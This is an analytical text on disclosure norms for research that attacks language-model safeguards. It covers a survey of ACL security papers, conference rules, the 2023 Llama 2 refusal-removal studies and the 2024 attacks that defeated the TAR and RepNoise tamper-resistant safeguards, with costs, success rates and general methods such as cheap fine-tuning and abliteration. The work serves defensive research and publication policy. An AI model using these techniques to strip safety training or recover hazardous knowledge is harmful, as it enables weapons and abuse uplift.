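Lent and colleagues examined whether researchers who study language model security follow these customs. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. They judged relevance by title, checking the abstract when the title was unclear. This left 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

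They coded the papers by hand. To find a discussion of ethics, they looked for a section on it, then read the parts where such a discussion usually appears, then searched the full text. For coordinated disclosure, they read the introduction, conclusion, footnotes and any sections on ethics or limitations, then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". They also followed the links to code, and counted a dead link or an empty repository as no usable code.

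Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 36 percent came without usable code. The papers without usable code did the least for defenders, because they gave other researchers nothing to run and reported no warning to any maker. Some of them proposed defences rather than attacks, though, so there may have been nobody to warn.

To check how much of the field they had covered, the researchers used citation records to estimate that the main ACL venues had published about 200 relevant papers, including 70 of their 80. None of the 80 reported disclosure. In a random sample, that would suggest that fewer than 4 percent of such papers do, but the researchers worked from search results sorted by relevance, so the figure is only a rough guide.

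The survey's headline numbers are also less relevant to open-weight safeguards than they appear. The survey covers many kinds of attacks on language models, including small changes to a text that cause a model to misread it, hidden triggers planted during training, and the recovery of private data. Most of the targets were old models such as Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves, for which there was no company to warn. Lent and colleagues still consider BERT and RoBERTa candidates for disclosure because many people use them, and they note that papers on newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either.

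The survey shows that authors and reviewers in this field did not treat disclosure as something a paper has to mention, which makes it hard to find out how often it happens. Even when a paper doesn't mention disclosure, a researcher might have emailed a company, received no answer and left that out.

Papers outside the sample show that researchers can report disclosure in a few sentences. In a 2024 paper cited by Lent and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others say that they told OpenAI about an attack on its models and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), researchers contacted the affected providers and divided their material into two sets. The public set described the tests but left out the most dangerous details. Only the providers and peer reviewers could get the full transcripts, under restrictions.

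### Sixty to ninety days, and code if appropriate

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication where coordinated disclosure is possible, and to say in the paper that they did. For open-weight models, they ask for a best effort. If the developer has no reporting channel, researchers can email the people who wrote the model's paper or open an issue on the site that hosts it.

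An issue on GitHub or Hugging Face is normally visible to everyone, so describing the attack there in detail would publish it. It is safer to use the issue only to ask for a private contact.

Retraining and testing a large model may take longer than 90 days, but that is enough time for a developer to reproduce an attack and postpone a release. It is also enough time for a safeguard's designers to dispute a mistaken result before publication, which may be more valuable because results on safeguards vary so much between laboratories.

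Lent and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure is hard to do at scale. The field encourages researchers to test their methods on as many models as possible. Software can run an attack on 30 models overnight, but each model may come from a different organisation, which someone then has to find, write to and negotiate with.

They recommend releasing code for a working demonstration when appropriate, and otherwise explaining in the paper why not. They argue that attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are too busy to do so. This is convincing when the attackers are expert teams or the more determined competent fine-tuners, but not when they are tool users. The argument also supports giving code to defenders more strongly than giving it to everyone.

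They also ask whether it is still right to publish the rest if the code is too dangerous to release. Researchers should probably ask this more often.

### What four conferences require of an attack paper

Researchers usually need a conference to accept their work, so conference rules may influence them more than advice does. The table compares the main provisions in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers its 2027 security conference, with those of NeurIPS (2026), ICLR and ACL Rolling Review. NeurIPS and ICLR are large machine-learning conferences, and ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main language-technology conferences.

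| Rules | Telling the maker | Code and details | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX | Authors should consult the 2026 guidelines, which call for prompt disclosure | Authors must list their code, data and models, and publish whatever they can | Allowed for "adversarial risk", with an explanation |
| NeurIPS | Authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure | Papers should contain enough information to reproduce the results | High-risk models should have safeguards that control their use |
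| ICLR | Authors should tell "appropriate parties" about potential problems | Methods should be transparent and reproducible | No specific provision |
| ACL Rolling Review | The checklist has no question about it | Authors report their best settings and computing budget, or explain why not | A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection |

USENIX has the most developed rules. Under its 2026 guidelines, the conference may reject a paper if the researchers did not disclose the flaw before submitting and gave no convincing reason for the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened. For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and still refers authors to the earlier guidelines. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but authors are less obliged to put their reasoning in writing.

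The effectiveness of the NeurIPS rule depends on the procedure it refers to. If a developer has no reporting channel, or has one that excludes jailbreaks, authors can comply without telling anyone who could act on the attack. It is also unclear who the "owner" of an open-weight system is once thousands of people hold copies. However, NeurIPS can enforce its code, and the penalties include revoking a paper's publication.

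ICLR's ethics code says that the appropriate parties for disclosure include anyone who may deploy the system. For a closed product, that might be the developer and a few corporate customers. For an open-weight model, it could be anyone with a suitable computer, so a literal reading would require public disclosure. ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020, and the drafters presumably didn't have this case in mind.

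ICLR's timetable matters more in practice. For the 2027 conference, ICLR set a submission deadline of September 16, 2026 and opened public discussion of the papers on October 29. A team that told the developer on the day of the deadline would have given about six weeks' notice, less than the 60 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. To give 90 days, it would have had to notify the developer by July 31. The team also couldn't keep the attack private by withdrawing the paper after the deadline, because ICLR keeps all the papers public, including withdrawn and rejected ones.

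ACL Rolling Review asks authors about the risks of their work and gives adversarial attacks as an example. It suggests precautions such as gated release and publishing defences alongside attacks, but does not ask whether authors told anyone about a flaw. Lent and colleagues drew their sample from this research community, so the missing question may help explain why they found no reports of disclosure, though many of the papers are older than the current checklist. Adding the question would take little effort, and the answers would be public, since the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper since 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

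### Reproducibility against withholding

All four sets of rules encourage authors to make their results reproducible, which for an attack on a safeguard means publishing how to do it. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report the best settings they found because these are "critically important for others to build on your work". The default in machine learning is therefore to disclose enough for competent fine-tuners to carry out the attack, and authors who want to disclose less have to ask for an exception.

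Some of the exceptions suit open-weight models better than others. In 2026 USENIX let authors withhold attack code to prevent misuse "before defenses are deployed". Read literally, this would let authors withhold an attack on an already released model forever. The 2027 exception, for "adversarial risk", fits better because it has no such condition. In its 2026 call for artefacts (code, data and other research materials), USENIX listed zero-day exploits as something authors might keep private, but warned that it would reject papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

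USENIX also partly addresses the problem of unverifiable claims by asking authors to submit their artefacts for review even when they don't intend to publish them. Only the assigned reviewers may see these artefacts. They could run an attack and confirm that it works, while the published paper leaves out the instructions for carrying it out. Readers would then rely on a few anonymous experts, who may not have had the time or hardware to run the attack, but that is better than relying on the authors alone.

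Machine-learning conferences could do something similar with their existing systems. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submitted code confidential. ICLR makes code public if authors upload it with the paper, but lets them send reviewers a private link during the discussion period. Neither conference requires reviewers to check code. Reviewers who are used to seeing essential settings may also think a paper that omits them is careless, but authors can reduce that risk by stating what they left out and why.

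Conferences can also delay publication. USENIX publishes first-round papers soon after the final versions are due in January 2027, but authors can ask it to hold a paper until the conference opens on August 11. That delay of almost seven months is far longer than the usual 90-day disclosure period and might give a developer time to release its next model.

These arrangements apply only to what the conference publishes. USENIX and ICLR allow authors to post their papers elsewhere during review, so a team can put the full attack method online before any reviewer has considered whether it should be public.

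## Withholding the method: the Llama 2 studies of 2023

Conference rules leave much of the decision about what to publish to researchers. In October 2023, two overlapping teams associated with Palisade Research announced that they had cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models. They published the results and the cost but chose to withhold the method. The safeguard they removed was ordinary refusal training, as tamper-resistant training was not yet common.

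### Two attacks for under $200 each

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, including "chat" versions trained to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training. Meta trained the models on examples of safe answers, then rewarded answers that a separate model scored as safe. Finally, it gave the models a reminder to be safe, collected their answers, and trained them to answer the same way without the reminder. Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage, according to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023).

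Gade and colleagues undid this work in the 13-billion-parameter chat model by fine-tuning it for less than $200. They estimated that the computing Meta originally used to train the model would have cost about $553,000.

On a public test of 520 harmful instructions, the model's refusal rate fell from 99 percent to about 2 percent. The team thought this test was repetitive and neglected biological weapons, so it wrote another, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The altered model, which the team called BadLlama, followed about 99.5 percent of requests in most categories and 90 percent of those for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of the eight general benchmarks.

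Three of the four researchers also attacked the largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). They again spent less than $200 and needed only one graphics processor (GPU). Using a search for stock phrases to count refusals, they found that the original model refused 618 of the 783 questions and the altered one refused 3. A person who read all of the altered model's answers found a fourth refusal. The team reports no such check of the original model's answers, so the 618 figure is less certain, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. On a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 62 percent and the altered one scored 63 percent.

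A model that no longer refuses may still give advice that doesn't work. An evaluator rated BadLlama's answers between moderately and very helpful, but neither team reported checking whether dangerous instructions would have worked. Gade and colleagues said they did not know how much harm Llama 2 could cause. They expected the worst uses to be deception, harassment and disinformation rather than weapons.

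### What the teams withheld and why

Gade and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training data and the training method because they worried others would misuse them. Lermen and colleagues withheld the weights, the data and the exact method, and would not share the weights even privately with anyone outside their research group.

Both teams published the general idea, the cost, the test results and some of the harmful answers. The 70B team also named its general fine-tuning technique and the hardware required, and offered to share its test questions on request. This is the second of the five levels of disclosure, which normally helps only expert teams, but competent fine-tuners already commonly used this technique for ordinary work.

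Lermen and colleagues considered two risks separately. The first was that someone would obtain the altered model and misuse it. They reasoned that the harm from a leak would depend on what attackers could already download. While they were working, other people released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with every request, and these answered most of the harmful prompts the team tried. The team judged this risk to be low because those models were available and because it had kept its own weights secure.

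The second risk was that someone would repeat the work and misuse the resulting model. The team didn't want to make that easy, so it withheld the data and the exact method. It believed that "the basic concept, cost, and results" were enough to convince readers, and accepted that the announcement might still inspire imitators.

Whether that is enough depends on who needs convincing. Lermen and colleagues mainly wanted to influence people who decide whether to release a model's weights. They urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before a release, since it can't be reversed, and hoped Meta would reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models. They accepted that open weights help other developers and some safety researchers, but expected future releases to do more harm than good. An executive or legislator considering such a release needs to know that someone can remove the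 safety training for $200, but doesn't need the fine-tuning settings used to do it.

Withholding the method did little harm to defenders in 2023, because few people were then designing the stronger safeguards it could have helped with. Lermen and colleagues cite only one experiment on making a model resist this kind of fine-tuning. It involved a much smaller model of a different type, and they doubted that its results would hold for a model like Llama.

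### Uncensored models that anyone could download

Withholding the altered weights could protect people only if attackers had nothing similar. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with a public model, WizardLM-uncensored. WizardLM-uncensored was built on the 13B version of Llama 2 and was the highest-ranked "uncensored" model of its kind on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The table shows the share of the 520 harmful instructions that each model refused.

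| Model | One attempt per instruction | Three attempts per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 99.03% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0% |

A user who tried the public model three times was refused no more often than a user who tried BadLlama once. The difference between the models was larger on the team's own test, where WizardLM-uncensored followed 60 to 80 percent of requests, depending on the category. The evaluator also rated its answers less helpful than BadLlama's in every category. So releasing BadLlama would have given tool users a better model than they had, but not a new kind of model.

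Most of the public uncensored models were easier to make. Their makers started from Meta's base model, which had not had safety training, and taught it to follow instructions using examples that contained no refusals. Gade called the success of this method "admittedly unsurprising". He preferred talking to BadLlama, which was made from the chat model and kept more of that model's conversational skill.

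Developers had also released unrestricted versions of Llama 2 at 7 and 70 billion parameters, and of two other model families. These releases support the 70B team's view that a leak of its model would have added little risk, but they also mean that keeping the model private can't have prevented much harm.

### Two other teams published that month

The recipe was different, because a model built from Meta's base version doesn't show how to remove the chat version's safeguards. But another team had already published a way to do that on 4 October 2023, nearly four weeks before the two Palisade papers.

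In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organisations, including the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They reported that the attack needed only one hour of GPU time. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of harmful test questions before the attack, and every model answered at least 98 percent afterwards. The team published its settings and explained how it had made the training data.

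Yang and colleagues acknowledged a notable risk of misuse, but argued that without openness, malicious people could use the attack secretly while nobody worked on preventing it. They supported releasing open-weight models and wanted developers to protect them better, for example by filtering harmful text out of the original training data. The Palisade teams had found nearly the same weakness but drew the opposite conclusion about policy. Each group's decision about disclosure fit its conclusion. Yang and colleagues published material that other researchers could use to build better safeguards, while the Palisade teams, who wanted developers to reconsider releasing weights, only needed to report their result and how much it cost to achieve.

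Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took a third approach a day later in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They removed the safety training from the 7B version of Llama 2 and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. One attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safety training, though to a lesser extent.

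Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing. Unlike Meta, OpenAI could still change what its customers used, and the team accepted that such changes might make the results harder to reproduce. The paper names no one else they told, though it thanks a Meta employee for comments on the draft.

The team released its code but withheld the harmful requests it had written and the models' answers, some of which contained what looked like real links to malicious websites. It added results on a public set of harmful prompts so that others could still check the work. The team reasoned that the code would help attackers little, because ordinary fine-tuning procedures already weakened the models. This release doesn't fit neatly into the five levels of disclosure, since the team published working code but withheld part of the recipe. It shows that a team can sometimes withhold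 dangerous data without making its claim impossible to check.

Gade and colleagues posted their paper on 31 October, the same day as the 70B study, and cited both of the earlier papers. By then, withholding details could protect only what was particular to their own version of the attack. Yang and colleagues had lacked the hardware to attack a model as large as 70B. The 70B study added the finding that one GPU was enough, and it published that finding. A competent fine-tuner could take the general technique from the 70B paper and a detailed procedure for smaller models from Yang and colleagues.

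Two readers of the 70B study replied that they had found the same weakness in their own projects but had not published it. One had no solution to offer and thought it wrong to publish a problem without one. The other's team planned to take its results privately to politicians.

Withholding may still have delayed a few people who couldn't follow the other papers or didn't know about them. Nobody measured this, but any delay was probably short because a full procedure was already public.

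### Badllama 3 and what it released

Within a year the attack had become much cheaper. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), part of the same Palisade Research series, describes attacks on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. Removing the safety training from the 70B version took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $2.50. Newer fine-tuning methods cut the time to 30 minutes. The smallest version took 5 minutes and cost less than 50 cents, or took half an hour on a free online service.

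The original 70B model complied with 7 percent of test requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and the altered versions complied with at least 96 percent. Volkov warned that this attack success rate counts attempts to answer, so a model could score highly with gibberish. He thought the answers looked reasonable but had not yet measured their quality. The altered models did about as well as the originals on most general tests, though their mathematics scores generally fell by a few points.

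Volkov also estimated how much GPU time it took to remove safety training from models of roughly similar ability. The estimates fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, though the 2022 figure is extrapolated from a different fine-tuning project. He attributed the drop to better algorithms. Researchers had developed most of these to make all fine-tuning more efficient, for which there is enormous legitimate demand, so keeping an attack recipe secret does not slow that kind of progress.

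The follow-up disclosed more about its methods than the 2023 studies had. Volkov described three general methods that other researchers had already published, including the one behind abliteration. He kept the training data private, as the earlier teams had. He promised a new version of the paper in August 2024 with open, reproducible evaluations, which would help readers check the results but would not be enough to let them carry out the attack. In a summary of the work, which he had submitted for a four-week course project, Volkov listed releasing those evaluations among its main contributions, although the paper still described this as future work.

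Palisade Research later changed its approach to weights as well. It posted an altered model, *Badllama-3.1-8B*, on Hugging Face as a gated release. Anyone can see that the model exists, but researchers have to email Palisade to request access.

According to Volkov, it took 20 days for someone to publish a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed. That person used abliteration and needed nothing that Palisade had kept private. Volkov also noted that an attacker can distribute the change as a small file that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

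The method for removing ordinary refusal training therefore became widely available because many people wanted unrestricted models and the skills needed to make one were common, not because Palisade's details leaked. The 2023 teams could keep their own version of the attack private, but they had no control over other versions.

### How far the warning persuaded people

The evidence is more favourable for the Palisade teams' claim about persuasion. A 2024 ICLR workshop accepted Lermen and Rogers-Smith's 70B study for a talk, although the team had published neither its data nor its exact method. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, later cited the study as evidence that the safeguards in open-weight models are brittle. FAR.AI was more open itself and released a public toolkit for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes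 its safeguards.

So the warning convinced some specialists even though the people who gave it withheld their method. It's less clear that it would have convinced them if nobody had published a method, because anyone who doubted the Palisade results could read Yang and colleagues' procedure or run Qi and colleagues' code. In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* explained the problem to policymakers and described the experiments of Qi and colleagues, whose code was public.

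The warning had less effect on Meta's decisions. It released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024, and Volkov was able to attack them. Meta may have accepted the finding but, like Yang and colleagues, thought the benefits of release outweighed the risks. OpenAI's fine-tuning of its own open-weight model in 2025 resembled the risk assessment the Palisade teams had asked for, but there is no evidence that their papers prompted it.

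The claim was also easy to believe. Meta had added the refusals by fine-tuning, so it was not very surprising that more fine-tuning could remove them, and a sceptical developer could test this for a few hundred dollars. A claim to have broken a tamper-resistant safeguard is harder to believe, because the safeguard's designers will have published tests in which it survived fine-tuning.

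## Full publication of the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

The 2024 papers introducing RepNoise and TAR, two tamper-resistant safeguards, reported tests in which the safeguards withstood fine-tuning. That December, researchers from Princeton University and Google reported that both safeguards could fail when they just repeated some of those tests, and they released their code publicly. Unlike the Llama 2 studies, this work contradicted published claims that a safeguard would hold.

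### What the designers promised

At each layer, a language model turns the text it is reading into long lists of numbers, called representations, which carry what the model knows about that text. TAR and RepNoise both scramble the representations of dangerous text. Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising Effectively Prevents Harmful Fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024). It trains a model until its representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, so that later fine-tuning should have no harmful information to build on. They reported that the smallest Llama 2 chat model, once trained with RepNoise, still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the safeguard.

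TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, was more ambitious. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and to keep it from coming back. They first scrambled the model's representations of these subjects, then ran 750 rounds of tamper-resistant training with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. Earlier work had tried to make the model predict dangerous text as badly as possible, but simulated attackers overcame that within a few steps. TAR instead trained the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the next word throughout the attack.

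TAR's designers tested it with 28 attacks. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, far longer than the attacks simulated in training. The unprotected model scored 70.5 percent on the hazardous-biology questions. The protected model scored 24 percent before the attacks, close to guessing, and averaged 31.3 percent after them. Models with other safeguards averaged between 57 and 60 percent after the same attacks. The designers concluded that attackers could not remove TAR even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and they put their models and code online.

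The same paper reported that two of the 28 attacks had defeated TAR. Both used a popular, cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The designers thought future work could easily fix this. They had also tested RepNoise and found that it hardly helped. After fine-tuning, the RepNoise model had an attack success rate of 74.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The two models had different starting points, so the comparison is rough. Still, by August 2024 it was public that RepNoise had failed another team's tests and that TAR had a weakness.

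### Repeating the designers' own attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) first tested the models that the safeguards' designers had released, using the designers' own code, data and settings. The team ran the same attacks five times each, changing only the random order in which the model saw the training examples. Xiangyu Qi, the first author, had also led the 2023 study that removed safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

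For TAR, the team repeated three of the original attacks. The designers had reported that two of these recovered nothing and the third raised the score to about 45 percent. This time, each attack pushed the score above 60 percent at least once, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise also failed in some repeats. At two of the three attack strengths the team tried, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as the original Llama 2.

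The designers had not misreported their results, which in both cases fell within the range of the five new runs. Their mistake was to treat one run as typical. Suppose an attack works one time in three. The safeguard would probably hold in a single test, but an attacker who tried five times would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also tell which attempt worked by asking the model questions, and discard the others.

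Qi and colleagues then improved the attacks. They found that widely used fine-tuning software broke both safeguards more consistently than the designers' custom programs did. They also worked out why TAR sometimes resisted attack, and used this to design a variant of the attack that reliably recovered most of the knowledge. It needed no more computing than the attacks in the original paper. By the team's rough count, a run took just under 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, or about an hour on one modern data-centre GPU.

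They also found that harmless training data could undo the safeguards. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text its designers had wanted it to keep restored much of the knowledge they had wanted to remove. Fine-tuning RepNoise on a small set of harmless examples had much the same effect. Because the models recovered this knowledge without being trained on it again, the safeguards had probably never removed it. The first public version of TAR even revealed some of it without any tampering. Its score rose from around 25 percent to over 45 percent when the team changed the format of the test questions.

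Mistakes in the test code made the original results even harder to interpret. In the appendix to their 2025 ICLR paper, Qi and colleagues note that 75.3 percent of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data its designers had used for training and for the attacks. Qi's team kept this overlap in its main experiments to keep the comparison fair, and reported a separate test without it.

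### How an average hid the worst attacks

For biological weapons, 20 of the 28 attacks in the TAR paper used the same basic procedure on the same data with different settings, so the test was less thorough than it sounds. Only two used the form of fine-tuning that defeated TAR. The paper's main table gave the average of all 28, so the other 26 results diluted the two worst.

An average over many attacks can hide the few that succeed. If 26 attacks leave the score at 25 percent and two restore it to the full 70.5 percent, the average is about 28 percent. That looks like an almost perfect defence, but an attacker who has read the paper will use one of the two attacks that work.

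In their revised TAR paper, published at ICLR in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues list the model's score after each of 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, averaged over three runs. Eighteen attacks left the score at 30 percent or below. Six raised it above 50 percent, and the most successful reached 68 percent. The average across all 26 was 35.2 percent. A developer could reasonably conclude from the average that TAR made the knowledge hard to recover, and from the highest score that it made almost no difference.

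The average describes the result for someone who picks an attack from the list at random. That might be relevant to a business that could weaken a safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own needs. But both defences were supposed to stop people who were trying to remove them, so the average is the wrong measure for a weapons safeguard.

The TAR paper charted the result of each biology attack and discussed the two that defeated TAR. But its abstract claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning without mentioning those two attacks, and a busy official is more likely to read the abstract than the chart. Qi and colleagues suggest that designers state the limits of their safeguards, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about TAR would have named the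 kinds of fine-tuning it resisted and excluded the kind that broke it.

### What TAR did to the rest of the model

TAR's designers reported a loss of ordinary ability that they called modest. The model's score fell from 67.3 to 54.9 percent on a test of general knowledge that left out the subjects closest to the removed one. Qi and colleagues ran more tests and found much larger losses. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for the original Llama 3 model and the two public versions of the TAR biology model.

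| Test | Original | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

If anything, these figures overstate TAR's performance. The protected models were so sensitive to small changes in how questions were presented that the team tried two formats and reported the better score for each test. General knowledge held up best, probably because that test is multiple choice and the model only has to choose one of four letters. When the model had to write out an answer, it often produced nonsense. The second version sometimes responded with gibberish to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

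The last row shows that both versions answered more harmful requests on general subjects than the original model did, which is odd for a safety method. Qi and colleagues suspect that the extra training had undone some of Meta's refusal training.

No company would sell a model that had lost nearly all its ability to do school mathematics, so these results may have done more than the attacks to show that TAR was not ready to use. The results also gave attackers no help, and a team worried about misuse could have published the whole table without explaining how to break the safeguard.

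### What the team released and whom it contacted

Qi and colleagues released their code and published the data sources and settings for their experiments, including the improved attacks. This is full publication, the fourth of the five levels of disclosure. Their reproducibility statement covers code and documentation, but not altered models.

The team said it contacted the designers of both safeguards to confirm that it had re-implemented their methods correctly, which is a narrower purpose than coordinated disclosure. The contact still gave designers a chance to object if they thought the new experiments were unfair. At the request of TAR's designers, the team used the newer version of their model for its main results, and it thanked members of both design teams for their feedback.

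In a two-sentence ethics statement, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their work points out ways around the safeguards, and predict a "net positive impact" because better evaluations will make models more secure. They do not say who might misuse the code or whether they considered leaving anything out. The second Palisade team, by contrast, had considered separately what would happen if its altered model leaked and if someone copied its method. The prediction may well be right, but the statement gives readers no way to judge it.

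A better argument for publication would have been that TAR and RepNoise were both applied to models that Meta had already released without them. Anyone who wanted the knowledge that TAR was hiding could download the original Llama 3 for free, and unlike the TAR version, it could still do arithmetic. Breaking TAR was slower and produced a worse model. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers already possessed everything that the attack could recover. The code could help them only if a developer later used TAR, or something like it, on a model that had never been public without protection.

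### The second version was not a response to the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues announced a second version of TAR on 14 October 2024. It fixed one of the problems described in the December paper before that paper appeared, which at first looks like a success for disclosure. The team had discovered that one of their datasets, meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, contained a good deal of the material they were trying to remove, so they had in effect been training the model to forget and remember the same subject. They cleaned the data and trained a new model.

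Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first version by then, and they describe the release of the second as independent of their work. Correcting the data fixed one weakness, so the new version no longer revealed its knowledge when someone changed the format of the questions. But it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning, and it was the model whose score rose above 60 percent in the repeated attacks.

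The final TAR paper shows the effect of the outside attack more clearly. In it, Tamirisa and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with finding that the results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training data. When Tamirisa's team looked for the cause, they found that their testing software had been overriding their random choices with a default. As a result, the test attacks presented data in orders already used in TAR's training.

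Once the fault was corrected, the designers saw the same variation too. They cut their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds, shortened the standard test attack to 500 steps, and ran each attack three times. In their original abstract they called tamper-resistance a "tractable problem", and in the new one they say only that progress is possible. They now claim more limited protection, but they found that it held against most 500-step attacks regardless of data order.

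This helped defenders quickly. The designers made a strong claim in August 2024 and had corrected it in print by the following year's conference.

### Earlier attacks on published defences

Machine-learning researchers had been breaking one another's defences for years. Much of this work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, such as a photograph of a cat changed so that an image classifier labels it a dog. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences published at leading conferences. The designers had often tried to break their own defences too, but the team succeeded by studying how each one worked and designing an attack for it.

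Tramèr and colleagues notified the designers of the defences they had broken. They also argued that no deployed system relied on these defences, so publishing the attacks put nobody at risk. Readers can check this claim, and if a deployed system did rely on the defences, the decision to publish would have to change. Qi and colleagues could have said the same of TAR and RepNoise in one sentence. Carlini worked on both papers, which may be why Qi and colleagues followed the same custom of full publication without defending it at length.

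The custom of publishing attacks in full developed around image classifiers, where a successful attack usually produces a wrong label. An attack on a weapons safeguard could have much worse consequences, so the case for publishing it depends more on whether anyone has deployed the defence. Even if no one has, published code stays online, and a developer might adopt a related defence two years later.

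Jakub Łucki and colleagues faced a similar decision with *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), which appeared a few months before the TAR attack. They examined unlearning methods that had not been presented as especially resistant to fine-tuning, chiefly RMU, which TAR's designers had used for comparison. They recovered most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in several ways, including a method related to abliteration and fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples. Some prompting attacks that earlier researchers had considered useless against unlearning also worked once the team adapted them.

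They too published their code. As with TAR, people had applied the unlearning to models whose unprotected versions were already public, so the code gave attackers little they didn't already have. Three members of the team, Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson, also worked on the attacks on TAR and RepNoise, so the two papers are not quite independent evidence of what researchers in general would choose to release. The papers do support each other on the technical point, because both found that safeguards had hidden the knowledge without removing it from the model.

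### Who could take up the work

In the 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Sarah Zhang found that TAR made a model more resistant to tampering than one without safeguards, but that the same attack could succeed in one run and fail in another. This agrees with the main finding of Qi and colleagues.

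Zhang wrote the thesis for a Master of Engineering degree, so a capable student with a supervisor and a university's computers could attack TAR without a team of leading specialists. That roughly fits the upper part of the competent fine-tuners' tier. But this is one case, and MIT is not a typical place to learn fine-tuning.

The thesis is weaker evidence that the release by Qi and colleagues enabled anyone. It is dated February 2025, two months after their preprint, and a student would normally have begun the experiments before the preprint appeared. TAR's designers had already released their models and a program for attacking them, which may have been all Zhang needed.

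Other signs of interest are weak. Both teams posted their code on GitHub, where users can bookmark a project with a star or copy it to their own account as a fork. Wei posted a lightly altered copy of the code by Tamirisa and colleagues, and an index of research software recorded one star and no forks for that copy. The original had 59 stars and seven forks. These counts leave out people who downloaded the code without an account, and they do not cover the attack paper's main repository. Even so, they suggest far less demand than there is for tools that remove refusals.

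Attackers probably gained most from the improved attack, which replaced an unreliable method with a dependable one, and from the finding that harmless data could restore dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues were unsure whether a lack of suitable data holds attackers back, and this finding suggests that for some safeguards it does not. The team probably could not have kept it secret while correcting the claims about unlearning, because it was their best evidence that the knowledge had never been removed.

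### Whether the correction needed working code

Qi and colleagues could have prompted the central correction by telling TAR's designers to run three of their own attacks five times and shuffle the data properly. The designers had the model, the code and the computers, so they could have found the variation, traced the software fault and reduced their claim without receiving anyone else's program.

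Outsiders could have checked it too, because the designers had published everything required. Releasing a safeguard's test suite also releases a collection of attacks, and TAR's included two that worked. A competent fine-tuner therefore had a public recipe for defeating TAR, written by its designers, before Qi and colleagues published. The correction depended on working code from the defenders. If they had withheld it, Qi and colleagues would have had to rebuild the tests from a description, and any difference in results could have been blamed on the rebuilding.

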